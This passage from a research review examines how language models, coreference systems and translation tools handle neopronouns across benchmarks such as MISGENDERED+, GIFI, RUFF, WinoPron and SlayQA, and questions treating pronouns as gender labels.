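| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 77.9% | 99.7% | 89.1% |

Given no examples, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 90% on every neopronoun. Both scored lowest on *vi*, at 95.3% and 92.9% respectively. Claude was right every time on *xe*. According to the paper's discussion, the leading models "still falter" on *xe* and *ze/hir*, but the paper's results contradict the claim about *xe*, and the test used *ze/zir*, not *ze/hir*.

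Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 got *he* right only 21.0% of the time and *she* 15.7%, but *thon* 70.0%. MISGENDERED+ suggests that the model learned from too little English, but this is unlikely. The model solved 92% of a set of English maths problems in *GIFI*, which tied for the best result there. It also answered 95% of the multiple-choice questions about gender and pronouns in MISGENDERED+ as the researchers expected.

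DeepSeek more probably had trouble with the format of the answer. It may, for example, have written a whole sentence where the marking program expected one word. Giving it a few examples raised its score on *he* to 77.9%. A few examples cannot teach a model the word *he*, but they can show what an answer should look like. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek's 30.7% on neopronouns without examples does not measure how well it knows them.

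Qwen-Turbo's errors look more like gaps in its knowledge of grammar. Without examples, it got over 91% of subject and object forms right across all pronouns, but only 52.0% of reflexives and 34.2% of independent possessives, such as *hers* and *xyrs*. Examples raised its overall accuracy by less than seven points.

Examples also lowered the score on *he* for every model except DeepSeek. Claude became nearly perfect on neopronouns but fell to 86.4% on *he*. Several unusual pronouns in the prompt may make a model less likely to choose a common one, as happened with LLaMA-7B and *they* in 2023. Developers who add examples to improve accuracy on neopronouns therefore need to check the other pronouns too.

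### How much of the rise is real?

The 7.7% from 2023 and the 97% from 2025 can't be compared directly to measure progress, because the two studies measured different things. Hossain and colleagues compared probabilities for 11 options, while the 2025 study sent prompts to the models through their companies' interfaces and marked the answers. Subramonian and colleagues found that these two kinds of scoring often give different results for the same model. The 2025 study also used new sentences, and its sample prompt lists all five forms of the pronoun, while the 7.7% includes items that listed only two. The nearest 2023 equivalent is the 9.4% for items that listed all five.

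The later paper also misreports some of the earlier results. It gives 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns, but Hossain and colleagues reported 34.2% and 7.7%. It says they tested ChatGPT, Alpaca and Flan-T5, none of which is among their 19 models. It also says ChatGPT scored around 75% on less common pronouns, which may be a confusion with TANGO, where ChatGPT scored 74%.

Even so, different scoring cannot explain most of the improvement. Gautam and colleagues also compared probabilities, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose *xe* correctly 96% of the time when the text mentioned one person. Guessing among the test's four options would be correct 25% of the time. Larger models had evidently learned to reuse *xe* in simple texts.

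### GIFI and free text in 2025

Progress in free text is harder to judge. *GIFI* adapts and extends TANGO to 2,200 openings covering 11 pronoun sets. It measures the share of pronouns in each continuation that belong to the set used in the opening. Averaged over all 11 sets, Claude 4 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.73, GPT-4 0.65 and GPT-2 0.22.

These scores are well below those in MISGENDERED+, partly because of how pronouns are counted. If a continuation about Sam, who uses *xe*, also mentions Sam's brother, a correct *he* for the brother lowers the score. Leaving out pronouns can also lower it. Omission may be a fault in a test of pronoun use, but it is not misgendering. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's texts contained no pronoun, which partly explains its low score.

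Writing free text is probably also inherently harder than filling in a blank. The model has to keep using the pronoun over several sentences and may need a form that the opening did not show. The fill-in task needs only one word, which the prompt has often just listed.

*GIFI* turns the 11 accuracies into a score for consistency:

GDR = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ mean)

The paper says that the gender diversity recognition (GDR) score takes both accuracy and variation into account, but multiplying every accuracy by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a model gets three pronoun sets right 90% of the time and the other eight 30% of the time. Its mean accuracy is 46.4%, its standard deviation is 26.7 points, and its GDR is 0.63. A model with accuracies of 30% and 10% on the same sets also gets 0.63, and a model that is right 5% of the time on every set gets a perfect 1. The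 plain accuracies are therefore more useful for judging fidelity.

The overall GIFI index has a similar drawback, because it averages GDR with six other scores, including tone, toxicity and consistency in maths. In the maths test, researchers put each of the 11 pronoun sets into the same word problems. The stronger models solved about as many with *xe*, *ze* or *thon* as with *he*. An unfamiliar pronoun evidently does not stop a capable model from reasoning about the rest of a question, but the model can solve the problem without using the pronoun.

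### RUFF and a second person

Gautam and colleagues built RUFF to test whether a model can keep two people's pronouns apart. It covers *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* in subject, object and dependent possessive forms. The researchers wrote 180 task sentences, one for each of 60 occupations in each form. Combining these with ten introductions and four pronoun sets gives 7,200 items without distractors, which are sentences about the second person. With up to five distractors, there are more than 5 million items, from which the researchers drew samples for testing.

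The task is easy for people. One of the researchers and an assistant each filled in 600 items and made a single slip.

With no distractor, all 37 model variants beat chance on average, but not on every pronoun. They did best with *he*, then *she*, and worse with *they* and *xe*. The smallest models that write text from left to right scored below chance on *xe*, and a few almost never chose it. Above about 6.7 billion parameters, left-to-right models did better on *xe* than on *they*. Gautam and colleagues say this could explain some of the poor results from 2023, since the models in MISGENDERED were mostly smaller. They also suggest that models may keep struggling with *they* because people find it harder to process when it refers to a specific person.

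Adding one distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Models such as GPT and Llama, which predict each token from the text before it, got steadily worse with more distractors. With five, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time. Encoder models such as BERT, which read the text on both sides of a gap, partly recovered after the first distractor. MosaicBERT, which has just 137 million parameters, scored 87% with five distractors.

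MosaicBERT's score may not mean that it keeps track of who uses which pronoun, because RUFF allows a shortcut. The introduction always comes first, so a program that copied the first pronoun in the text would get every item right. The task sentence also always needs the same form as the introduction, so a model never has to turn *xe* into *xyr*. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe their results as a generous estimate, which makes the low scores stronger evidence than the high ones.

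To find out why models fail, the researchers sorted the errors by likely cause. In the item about the baker, answering *she* would repeat the distractor's pronoun. Answering *he* would be a return to the model's default if it guesses *he* for a baker when it has no other information. These two explanations accounted for 74% to 93% of errors, excluding cases where both predict the same pronoun. Repeating the distractor was the main cause for most models, and it became more common in left-to-right models as distractors were added.

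The researchers also tested chat versions of Llama 2 and a family of models trained to follow instructions, sometimes prompting them to think step by step. Distractors reduced performance in the same way. The researchers did not test models available only through a company's interface, because the company might use the test items as training data. The results therefore leave out the chatbots that did best on MISGENDERED+.

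### German, where the noun gives a clue

German nouns and articles provide extra information about which pronoun to use. Mewes and colleagues built GRUFF, a German counterpart to RUFF with over 7 million possible items. It pairs *er* (he) with masculine nouns, *sie* (she) with feminine ones, and the neopronouns *en* and *xier* with two newer kinds of gender-neutral noun, as in *de Tierarzte* and *dier Tierarzt\*in* (both "the vet").

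The researchers first gave seven models a task sentence with no introduction. The models nearly always chose *sie* after *die Tierärztin*, and they did equally well with *er*. They almost never chose a neopronoun after a gender-neutral noun, even though the researchers accepted either *en* or *xier*. The models could reuse a neopronoun once an introduction had used it. A German speaker who writes only *dier Tierarzt\*in* therefore can't count on these models to infer *xier*, but using *xier* once makes a large difference.

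These are the averages over all items with an introduction and between zero and five distractors:

| Pronoun | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| xier | 66.7% |
| en | 23.5% |

On average, *xier* scored as high as *er*, but its scores varied much more between models and settings. Some of its success may come from averaging probabilities over tokens, which can inflate the score of a word split into several tokens. *En* does not get this boost, and a huge number of German words end in the same two letters. The noun does not explain *en*'s low score, since the pattern stayed the same when the researchers swapped the nouns paired with *en* and *xier*.

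Distractors also caused large drops in accuracy in German, despite the extra clues, and most errors again repeated the other person's pronoun. German readers made no mistakes on 600 items. The study tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but no reasoning models or chatbots with extensive further training.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them keep track of two people. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six ordinary models with versions further trained on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, mostly in maths, code and logic. It used three coreference datasets and three tests of fidelity: a sample of MISGENDERED, RUFF with no distractors, and RUFF with one distractor.

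The extra training raised accuracy by a relative 31% on average, so a model that had scored 40% would rise to about 52%. Accuracy improved on all six datasets, but on RUFF with one distractor most models ended up only just above chance (picking at random between the right pronoun and the distractor's). Models also scored about 20 points lower on fidelity than on coreference.

Some of the improvement had little to do with pronouns. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, and many of their answers were incomplete or gave two pronouns at once. The extra training nearly eliminated such answers. The sixth, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, could already follow instructions. It improved less on coreference and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors.

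In one item, the text gives Elijah's pronouns as *ae/aer/aer* and asks for the object form. The model wrote that it did not know these pronouns well, compared them with *he/him* and *they/them*, and concluded that *aer* was the object form. This method could work for any pronoun set whose forms appear in the prompt, including one absent from the model's training data. Gautam judged the written reasoning plausible in 78% of the 116 answers that became correct after the extra training, but written steps do not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The main results combine all pronouns, so they do not show how much the training improved performance on neopronouns.

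### What happens inside a model

Trinley and colleagues looked for the cause of these errors inside ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They tested three explanations, which were recency, stereotype and binding, the link between a person and the stated pronoun. Only binding reliably gives the right answer, while recency and stereotype lead to errors like those in RUFF.

All three explanations influenced the models' choices, but binding mattered least. The researchers measured this by removing one or two explanations from their combined prediction of each model's choices. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.915 both with all three and without binding, but fell to 0.700 with binding alone. The measure separates the explanations less well in some models. For the largest OLMo model, binding alone reached 0.980,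 compared with 0.991 for all three.

Experiments with attention heads, components that copy information from earlier parts of a text, also suggest that some models may encode the right pronoun but repeat a recent word instead. Trinley and colleagues switched off heads that seemed to repeat recent words. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test sentences. Switching off such heads did not always help, and it lowered accuracy in the smallest OLMo model.

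The study left out neopronouns, but if they depend on the same processes, people who use *xe* are at a particular disadvantage. Stereotype sometimes produces the correct *he* or *she* by luck, but no occupation has *xe* as its typical pronoun. Recency produces *xe* only if it was the last pronoun in the text, so once another person's pronoun appears, only binding can supply the right answer. This would also fit the RUFF results, in which large models reused *xe* well until a distractor appeared.

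### Which abilities have improved

Models have improved most clearly at filling a gap with a stated neopronoun when the text is about one person. The best chatbots of 2025 did this almost perfectly, even with rare sets such as *vi* and *ae*. Models have also become better at using a neopronoun in free text since GPT-2, but no comparable measurements show how much they have improved since 2023, when ChatGPT scored 74%. Claude 4 scored 0.75 in *GIFI*, which used more pronoun sets and counted differently, so that score cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT's.

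Every group of models that researchers have tested on RUFF or GRUFF is still unreliable at keeping two people's pronouns apart. It is too early to say whether leading chatbots share the problem to the same degree, because researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet only the one-person test. Extra training in reasoning helped weaker models only modestly, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away.

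The newest models tested in these studies date from mid-2025. Running RUFF on current chatbots, with separate results for *xe*, would show whether they can keep using a neopronoun correctly when a text mentions someone else. The test should also change the order of the sentences and ask for a form of the pronoun that the text has not yet used, so that a model cannot succeed by copying the first pronoun.

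## Neopronouns in coreference, question answering and translation tests

Coreference and question answering tests measure whether a model understands a neopronoun it reads, while pronoun fidelity tests measure whether it can produce one. *Do They Understand Them?* mostly tests production, despite its title.

Understanding a neopronoun is often easier than producing one, because the word is already in the text and the rest of the sentence helps. In "Sam thanked the driver because xe had waited", even a reader who has never seen *xe* can tell that the driver waited. To produce *xe*, a model has to choose it over much more common words, and *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* found that nearly all models that replaced a neopronoun mostly chose *he* or *she*. But a model can produce *xe* without understanding it, for example by copying the first pronoun in the text, which is enough to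 pass RUFF. So a good score on one ability is weak evidence of the other.

The harms also differ, because a production error misgenders someone, while an understanding error loses information about them. Cao and Daumé give the example of a search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person. If it can't connect *xyr* to anyone, it may miss pages about people who use *xe*. Software that reads résumés could also overlook the earlier jobs of someone who has since changed pronouns.

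### MAP and GICoref

Cao and Daumé built two English coreference corpora that include neopronouns. MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun) follows the design of GAP, except that the two people named in each Wikipedia passage may have different genders. The researchers removed clues about gender to see which ones mattered. They replaced *he* and *she* with *they*, *xey* or *ze*, reduced first names to initials, changed words like *sister* to *sibling*, and deleted titles such as *Mrs.*

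Replacing the pronouns sharply lowered the accuracy of five coreference systems, but it also lowered the accuracy of paid human readers. In a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt and her brother, the US president Lyndon B. Johnson, *she* can only mean Rebekah, but *ze* could mean either. The drop therefore comes at least partly from losing the gender clue, so MAP is better evidence of how much people and software rely on gender than of how well software handles *ze*.

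GICoref (Gender Inclusive Coreference) avoids this problem by using text with its original pronouns. It has 95 documents from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction whose writers gave permission. Of its pronouns, 35% are forms of *they*, 27% of *he*, 20% of *she*, and 18% are neopronouns. Some people in the documents change their name or pronouns partway through. The annotations also mark where a text misgenders someone or uses a trans person's former name.

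The same five systems scored between 32.5 and 34.3 on GICoref, measured by LEA, a version of F1 that compares whole groups of linked words. One of them had scored about 60 on a standard test. These scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from pronouns, because GICoref's fan fiction and magazine articles differ from the usual test material in many other ways.

A simpler and more informative measurement is whether a system detects that a pronoun refers to someone, which it must do before it can link the pronoun to a person. Every system detected at least 95% of the forms of *he* and *she*. The average was about 90% for *they* and about 13% for neopronouns, and two systems never detected any neopronouns. All five systems date from 2017 or earlier, but later systems have failed in the same way.

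### What WinoPron adds

Some of the best evidence on later systems comes from WinoPron, the revised Winogender test by Gautam and colleagues. Its overall scores showed LingMess, a specialized system, almost completely failing on *xe*. Splitting F1 into its two parts, precision (the share of links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links found), helps explain why. The researchers also wrote simpler versions of the sentences that mention only one person, so that there is nobody else to confuse with the right answer:

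| System | Precision for xe, two people | Recall for xe, two people | Recall for he, one person | Recall for xe, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 100.0% | 4.4% | 86.4% | 1.1% |
| CAW-coref | 88.1% | 24.7% | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| SpanBERT-large | 69.3% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.6% | 87.5% | 87.4% | 68.0% |

LingMess hardly ever linked *xe* to anyone, even when the sentence mentioned only one person, so it rarely linked *xe* to the wrong person. CAW-coref, another specialized system, had the same problem to a lesser degree. SpanBERT-large easily recognised *xe* in the one-person sentences. It made most of its errors when it had to choose between two people, and it also made errors there with *he*.

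FLAN-T5-xl did worse with *xe* in sentences that mentioned one person than in the harder sentences that mentioned two. Gautam and colleagues say the lists of possible answers in some prompts confused the model on the one-person sentences. The same prompts hurt its performance much less with *he*, so its good score on the two-person sentences may overstate how reliably it handles *xe*.

WinoPron also corrects an imbalance in grammatical form. Of the 120 original Winogender templates, 89 use a subject pronoun, 27 a possessive and 4 an object pronoun. WinoPron has 120 of each. Every system did worst on object pronouns. FLAN-T5-xl, for instance, got 94.3% of subject pronouns right and 81.9% of object pronouns. The researchers suspect this is partly because *him* is less frequent in large corpora.

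A system's bias can differ between forms of the same pronoun set. The smaller SpanBERT model linked *them* to a manager too often and *their* too rarely. A test that includes only *xe* therefore may not show how a system handles *xem* and *xyr*.

The best systems are also less reliable than their total scores suggest. WinoPron keeps Winogender's paired design, so a system that always chose the same person would get half the sentences right without solving any pair. FLAN-T5-xl got both sentences right in 51.4% of pairs across all four pronouns, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

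Another Winogender-style test, WinoNB, covers only *they*. *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022) used it to check whether systems can tell when *they* means one person, and found that the systems lean towards the plural reading. This difficulty is specific to *they*, so the results don't show how systems handle neopronouns.

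### Retraining on substituted pronouns

If a system fails because it has never seen a pronoun, an obvious remedy is to train it on examples. In *Transforming Dutch*, van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) tried this with a Dutch coreference system and the pronouns *hen* and *die*. Their corpus of 861 documents uses *die* 7,282 times and *hen* 290 times, but never as a pronoun for a single person.

They made four versions of the test documents, each using only one pronoun: *hij* (he), *zij* (she), *hen* or *die*. They also replaced people's names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that a mother called *hij* would not confuse the system. In a sample of 1,111 replacements, 17 were wrong. One changed a man's "wife" to his "person", because Dutch *vrouw* means both "wife" and "woman".

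Ordinary coreference scores can hide pronoun errors, since pronouns are only some of the words that a system has to link. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, had already found that gender-neutral pronouns in Danish, English and Swedish made language models perform worse, but the small drop in their Danish coreference score did not show how many pronouns the system had missed. van Boven and colleagues therefore introduced a separate score:

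pronoun score = pronouns linked to at least one correct earlier mention ÷ all third-person singular pronouns

In one example, Raven enters a kitchen and "they asked their roommate" a question. A system that misses *they* but links *their* to Raven gets a pronoun score of 50% but an LEA score of 86%. The two scores also diverged in the Dutch results, where *die* was only 2.9 points behind *hij* on LEA but 30.9 points behind on the pronoun score.

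The researchers then gave the system further training on documents in which *hen* or *die* replaced every *hij* and *zij*. They compared this with delexicalisation, which replaces every pronoun with a placeholder for its grammatical role, so that "he laughed" and "xe laughed" both become "SUBJECT laughed". The hope is that a system trained this way will learn to recognise a pronoun from its position, whatever the word is. The last column of the table gives the score on six Dutch neopronouns, such as *dee* and *zem*, that were not in the training documents:

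| Further training | hij | zij | hen | die | Unseen neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Substituted pronouns | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 53.4% |
| Placeholders | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% | 49.6% |

Substitution nearly removed the gap for *hen* and *die*, but lowered LEA on the original documents by 0.58 points. It needed very little text, since the score for *die* rose by almost 13 points with only seven documents, about half for each pronoun.

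The method did little for pronouns that the system had not seen. According to the paper's summary, its success "extends to previously unseen neopronouns", but this is true only if a developer retrains the system on each new pronoun. Retraining on three documents raised the average score from 49.7% to 67.3%, and retraining on fifteen raised it to 84.5%. Scores before this retraining depended heavily on spelling. *Zhij*, which resembles both *hij* and *zij*, scored 84.6%, and *zem* scored 35.7%.

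Fifteen documents is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of rewritten biographies that Ovalle and colleagues used in their English experiments. Small models trained on those biographies barely learned to produce *xe* until the researchers gave it its own tokens. The languages, models and scores all differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a system can learn to recognise a pronoun well before it can learn to use one.

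The Dutch result comes from a test of one system, and the same program produced both the training and the test documents. Most of those documents were originally about people called *he* or *she*. Van Boven and colleagues warn that the improvement may not carry over to text by non-binary people, and note that they did not involve non-binary or trans people in the work.

### What a placeholder costs

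Delexicalisation may have failed in Dutch because the system trained on placeholders and then had to read real pronouns. Lauscher and colleagues tested the other combinations in English, using OntoNotes, a standard coreference benchmark of news, conversation and web text. They replaced 98,677 pronouns across its training, development and test portions:

| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
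| Ordinary pronouns | Ordinary pronouns | 80.6 |
| Ordinary pronouns | Placeholders | 59.4 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 76.4 |

A system trained on real pronouns lost 21.2 points when placeholders replaced them, while one trained on placeholders lost only 4.2. The loss from replacing only gendered pronouns might be smaller still, because the researchers also replaced *I*, *you* and other pronouns that don't mark gender. They call the result highly encouraging because a system trained on placeholders would treat *xe* exactly like *he*.

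It would do so only if the software first replaced *xe* with a placeholder. That requires another program to recognise *xe* as a pronoun, and LingMess and the older systems seem to fail at this step. Björklund and Devinney (2023) showed in *Computer, enhence* that the step can be fixed for Swedish *hen*. After retraining on a few hundred examples, software that labels each word's grammatical class became as accurate on *hen* as on gendered pronouns. But a developer who has to collect examples of each new pronoun for the labelling program could use them to retrain the coreference system directly.

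Placeholders also remove useful information. If a text has established that Sam uses *xe* and Alex uses *she*, the pronoun in "Sam called Alex when xe got home" shows that Sam got home. With a placeholder, the sentence is ambiguous. Delexicalisation makes the system treat all pronouns equally, but it does so partly by preventing the system from learning which one a person uses.

### SlayQA, a question-answering test

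Coreference tests measure whether a model can identify who a pronoun refers to. Bunzeck and Zarrieß instead tested whether neopronouns interfere with answering ordinary questions. They started with 35,364 items from Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning that contains no neopronouns. They kept only items in which pronouns referred to at least two named people, because a model can't confuse one person with another when there is only one. This left 1,985 items, of which 1,388 contained a form of *he* or *she*.

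To create SlayQA, a program replaced all forms of *he* in each example with one randomly chosen neopronoun set and all forms of *she* with another. It left *they* unchanged because software could not reliably tell whether the word was singular or plural.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested five small open models on both versions. They combined the context and question with each of the three answers and took the most predictable text as the model's choice. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

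| Model | Original items | SlayQA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 42.87% | 42.21% | −0.66 |
| RedPajama-3B, base | 43.30% | 40.99% | −2.31 |
| RedPajama-3B, instruction-trained | 41.35% | 40.78% | −0.57 |
| RedPajama-3B, chat | 43.95% | 41.93% | −2.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.40% | 44.16% | −2.24 |

Llama's scores correspond to 644 correct answers on the original items and 613 on SlayQA, a difference of 31. If the two scores came from separate random samples of 1,388 items, the standard error of the difference would be:

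√(0.464 × 0.536 ÷ 1,388 + 0.442 × 0.558 ÷ 1,388) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

On this calculation, the drop could easily be noise. It is about 1.2 standard errors, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.5.

But the samples are not separate. Each SlayQA item has an original twin, so a paired test can ignore the items on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. Only two numbers matter: *b*, the items that Llama got right only with the original pronouns, and *c*, those it got right only with neopronouns. McNemar's test, the usual method for such pairs, divides their difference by the square root of their sum:

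z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 31 ÷ √(b + c)

The totals give *b* − *c* = 31 but not *b* + *c*, the number of items on which Llama's result changed. If it changed on 151 items (91 losses and 60 gains), *z* is 2.5, and chance would produce such a difference only about 1% of the time. If it changed on 401 items (216 losses and 185 gains), *z* is 1.5, and the difference could well be chance. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if the result changed on fewer than about 250 items, or 18% of the test. Bunzeck and Zarrieß published only the totals, but they released both sets of items, so anyone who reruns the models can count *b* and *c*.

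All five models did worse on SlayQA, which is some evidence of a real effect. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall one time in 32. That figure overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and three of them are versions of one model. Bunzeck and Zarrieß note that the differences between models could be due to random variation in training.

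Even a real effect would be hard to interpret, because the models could barely do the task. Llama scored only 13 points above guessing on the original items. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly, since even the largest Llama 3 model scores only 53.7% on Social IQa. But that figure measures overall accuracy, and the effect of neopronouns could still grow or disappear in a better model. The researchers also describe some of the test's "correct" answers as borderline nonsensical, which limits what any model's score can show.

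### The son who stayed a son

One SlayQA item shows what pronoun substitution leaves unchanged. The original describes a woman, Sydney, who catches her son with cannabis. The new version reads "Sydney caught xyr son Austin smoking pot when xe told em not to", and the question is what will happen to Sydney. The correct answer is that Sydney will be angry, and one wrong answer is that Sydney will be grounded.

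The program changed Austin's pronoun from *him* to *em* but left *son* unchanged. A son can use *em*, but nobody wrote the sentence about a son who does, and the combination may be unusual for a model because *son* normally goes with *he*. If the model gets the item wrong, the cause could be the neopronoun, the mismatch with *son*, or both.

The word *son* can also make the item easier because it shows that Sydney is the parent. Parents are not usually grounded, so a model can answer correctly without knowing who *xe* or *em* refers to. Testing whether the model understands the pronouns would require a question that depends on them, such as who told whom to stop.

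Van Boven and colleagues would have changed *son* to *child*, as would Cao and Daumé in MAP. That removes the mismatch, but replacing nouns can create other errors, as it did when a wife became a "person" in the Dutch data. Some Social IQa items also call the same person both *he* and *they*. If only *he* is changed, that person has a neopronoun in one sentence and *they* in the next, and a model could reasonably treat the two pronouns as referring to different people.

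### Commercial translation

A translation system has to recognise *xe* in the source sentence and then choose something suitable in a language that may have no established equivalent.

*What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL on 164 English sentences. The sentences covered eight pronoun sets: *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey*, a nounself set based on *vamp*, an emoji and the number 0. All three systems translated the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian, and Google Translate and Bing also translated them into Farsi. Native speakers then judged the translations.

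The systems translated *he* and *she* 89% of the time and *they* 90% of the time, and almost never copied these pronouns unchanged into the translation. The systems copied *xe* and *ey* unchanged about 58% of the time, and the number pronoun 74% of the time.

Lauscher and colleagues do not count copying as an error in itself, because someone might want the same pronoun in every language. But the systems often copied the word without treating it as a pronoun. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became a sentence about "einen Eir-Ring", as if Eir were a type or brand of ring. In another sentence, *vam* was capitalized like a name. *Eirs* became *Eurren*, which is not a German word.

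When a system did translate *xe* or *ey*, it chose a gendered pronoun 56% of the time, which would probably misgender the person. It kept *they* neutral more often, in 65% of the cases where it chose an existing singular pronoun. An unfamiliar pronoun could also damage the rest of the sentence. The share of grammatical translations was up to 16 percentage points lower than with *he* and *she*, with the largest drop for emoji. Even with *they*, only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

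The researchers also had the systems translate 48 Danish sentences into English, with *han* (he), *hun* (she) or the gender-neutral *hen*. English has *they* as an equivalent for *hen*, but none of the systems used it. The systems translated *hen* as *he* about 72% of the time. Either they did not recognize *hen* as gender-neutral or they produced *he* anyway, and the translations alone don't show which.

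A good translation is harder to define. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 44 people, recruited mainly through LGBTQ groups, about how they would want software to translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular choice was a matching pronoun in the other language, but many preferred to avoid pronouns or copy the original one. When participants translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" into German, some repeated Liam's name, some wrote *die Person*, some left out the second subject, and others used the neopronoun *dey*. The researchers recommend letting users choose. A benchmark that accepts only one translation would mark some people's preferred wording as wrong.

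These results are for systems from 2022 and 2023. Repeating the test on current ones would take little work, since it needs only 164 sentences and a few native speakers.

### When word endings do the work

Newer translation tests focus more on the other words that carry gender in languages such as French and Italian. *FairTranslate* (2025) has 2,418 English-French sentence pairs about people in various occupations, with male, female and inclusive versions. Researchers can compare the three versions directly, but the design returns to three classes, and the label "inclusive" does not indicate whether a person uses *they*, *xe* or something else.

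Italian often omits subject pronouns, so a sentence about a new teacher may show gender only in its endings. *Nuovo* (new) is masculine and *nuova* is feminine. Some writers use a neomorpheme, a new ending that is neither, such as the schwa in *nuovə*. Italian has several competing neomorphemes, just as English has several neopronouns.

*Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Neo-GATE, an English–Italian test that lets researchers choose which gender-neutral endings to use. Each English sentence has three Italian reference translations: one masculine, one feminine, and one with a placeholder wherever an ending would show gender. Researchers replace the placeholders with their chosen endings and score translations against the result. *GFG* (2024), a set of tests for gender-fair Italian, used the schwa (ə).

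Unlike delexicalisation, Neo-GATE uses placeholders only in the answer key, so they hide nothing from the system being tested. They can be filled with any set of endings, including future ones, without changing the test sentences. An English test could use placeholders in the same way for the five forms of a pronoun.

Neo-GATE's English sentences never indicate anyone's gender, so the benchmark tests whether a system can write neutrally about an unknown person. It does not test whether the system handles a stated pronoun correctly, and a system with a perfect score could still translate *xe* as "he".

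## Why a pronoun is not a gender label, and what misgendering tests measure

Many gender bias datasets contain pronouns but no record of anyone's gender. Researchers who use them still report results for men and women, and sometimes for non-binary people. To do so, they rely on a chain of assumptions:

1. Pronouns fall into a few classes, and each person belongs to one class.
2. Each class matches a gender, so *she* goes with women, *he* with men and everything else with non-binary people.
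3. A pronoun in a text therefore reveals its referent's gender.
4. If a system handles one class worse than another, it is therefore biased against that gender.

This works for most people who go by *he* or *she*. It often fails for the people whom neopronoun tests should cover.

### People who do not fit the classes

Sorting people by pronoun puts many of them in more than one class. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI, and six of them used more than one pronoun set. If one newspaper calls such a person *she* and another uses *they*, a dataset built from both will count that person once as a woman and once as non-binary. Dev and colleagues also describe non-binary people who accept *she* at work, where they have not come out, and go by *they* elsewhere. Someone who has changed from *he* to *xe* is still called *he* in older articles.

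The classes also match genders only loosely. Non-binary men may combine *he* and *they*, for example, and some people who use *they* are not non-binary. There is less evidence about neopronouns. Hossain and colleagues gave no figures on how many men and women use them, and the Gender Census excludes anyone who is wholly a man or a woman.

Some systems make the reverse assumption and infer pronouns from gender. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) cites a proposal for electronic health records that assigns *he* or *she* to transgender patients and *they* to genderqueer patients (people whose gender is not simply male or female). Under this scheme, a genderqueer patient who uses *xe* would have the wrong pronoun on file, an error that could be avoided by asking the patient.

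The step from an unequal result to gender bias causes trouble even when the pronouns are right. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* calls its 11 pronoun sets "gender identities". Two of its seven scores come from prompts that do not indicate anyone's gender, such as "My friend is a doctor". The researchers count the pronouns in a model's continuations, leave out *they*, and compare each remaining set's share with an equal split:

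fairness = 1 − average over prompts of the sum of (share of each set − 1 ÷ number of sets)²

With ten pronoun sets left, a model that always writes *she* scores 0.10, and one that splits its answers evenly between *he* and *she* scores 0.60. To score 1, a model would have to use a neopronoun for eight friends out of ten. No known population uses neopronouns at that rate, so a model can score below 1 without being biased against anyone.

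A difference in how well a system handles pronouns can matter even when nobody knows the genders involved. If a coreference system correctly links *he* to the person it refers to but fails to do so with *xe*, everyone who goes by *xe* gets worse results, whether they are men, women or neither. Researchers can report that as a failure on *xe*. To call it gender bias, they would also need evidence about who uses *xe*, or that the system is responding to gender and not just to an unfamiliar word.

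### How much a pronoun says about gender

A defender of these datasets can reply that pronouns still carry statistical information about gender. Lauscher and colleagues list gender among the things English pronouns can convey, and most people called *she* are women.

A made-up population shows how strongly a pronoun can indicate gender. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 100,000 are non-binary and that the rest are half women and half men. Suppose also that *she* is used by all the women, none of the men, and 34.1% of the non-binary people, which is the share of participants who accepted *she* in the 2025 Gender Census. Then 49,500 of the 49,841 people who go by *she* are women, or 99.3%.

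For *xe*, the answer depends on how many men and women use it:

| Men and women who use xe | Their number | Non-binary people who use xe | Share of xe users who are non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 88 | 90% |
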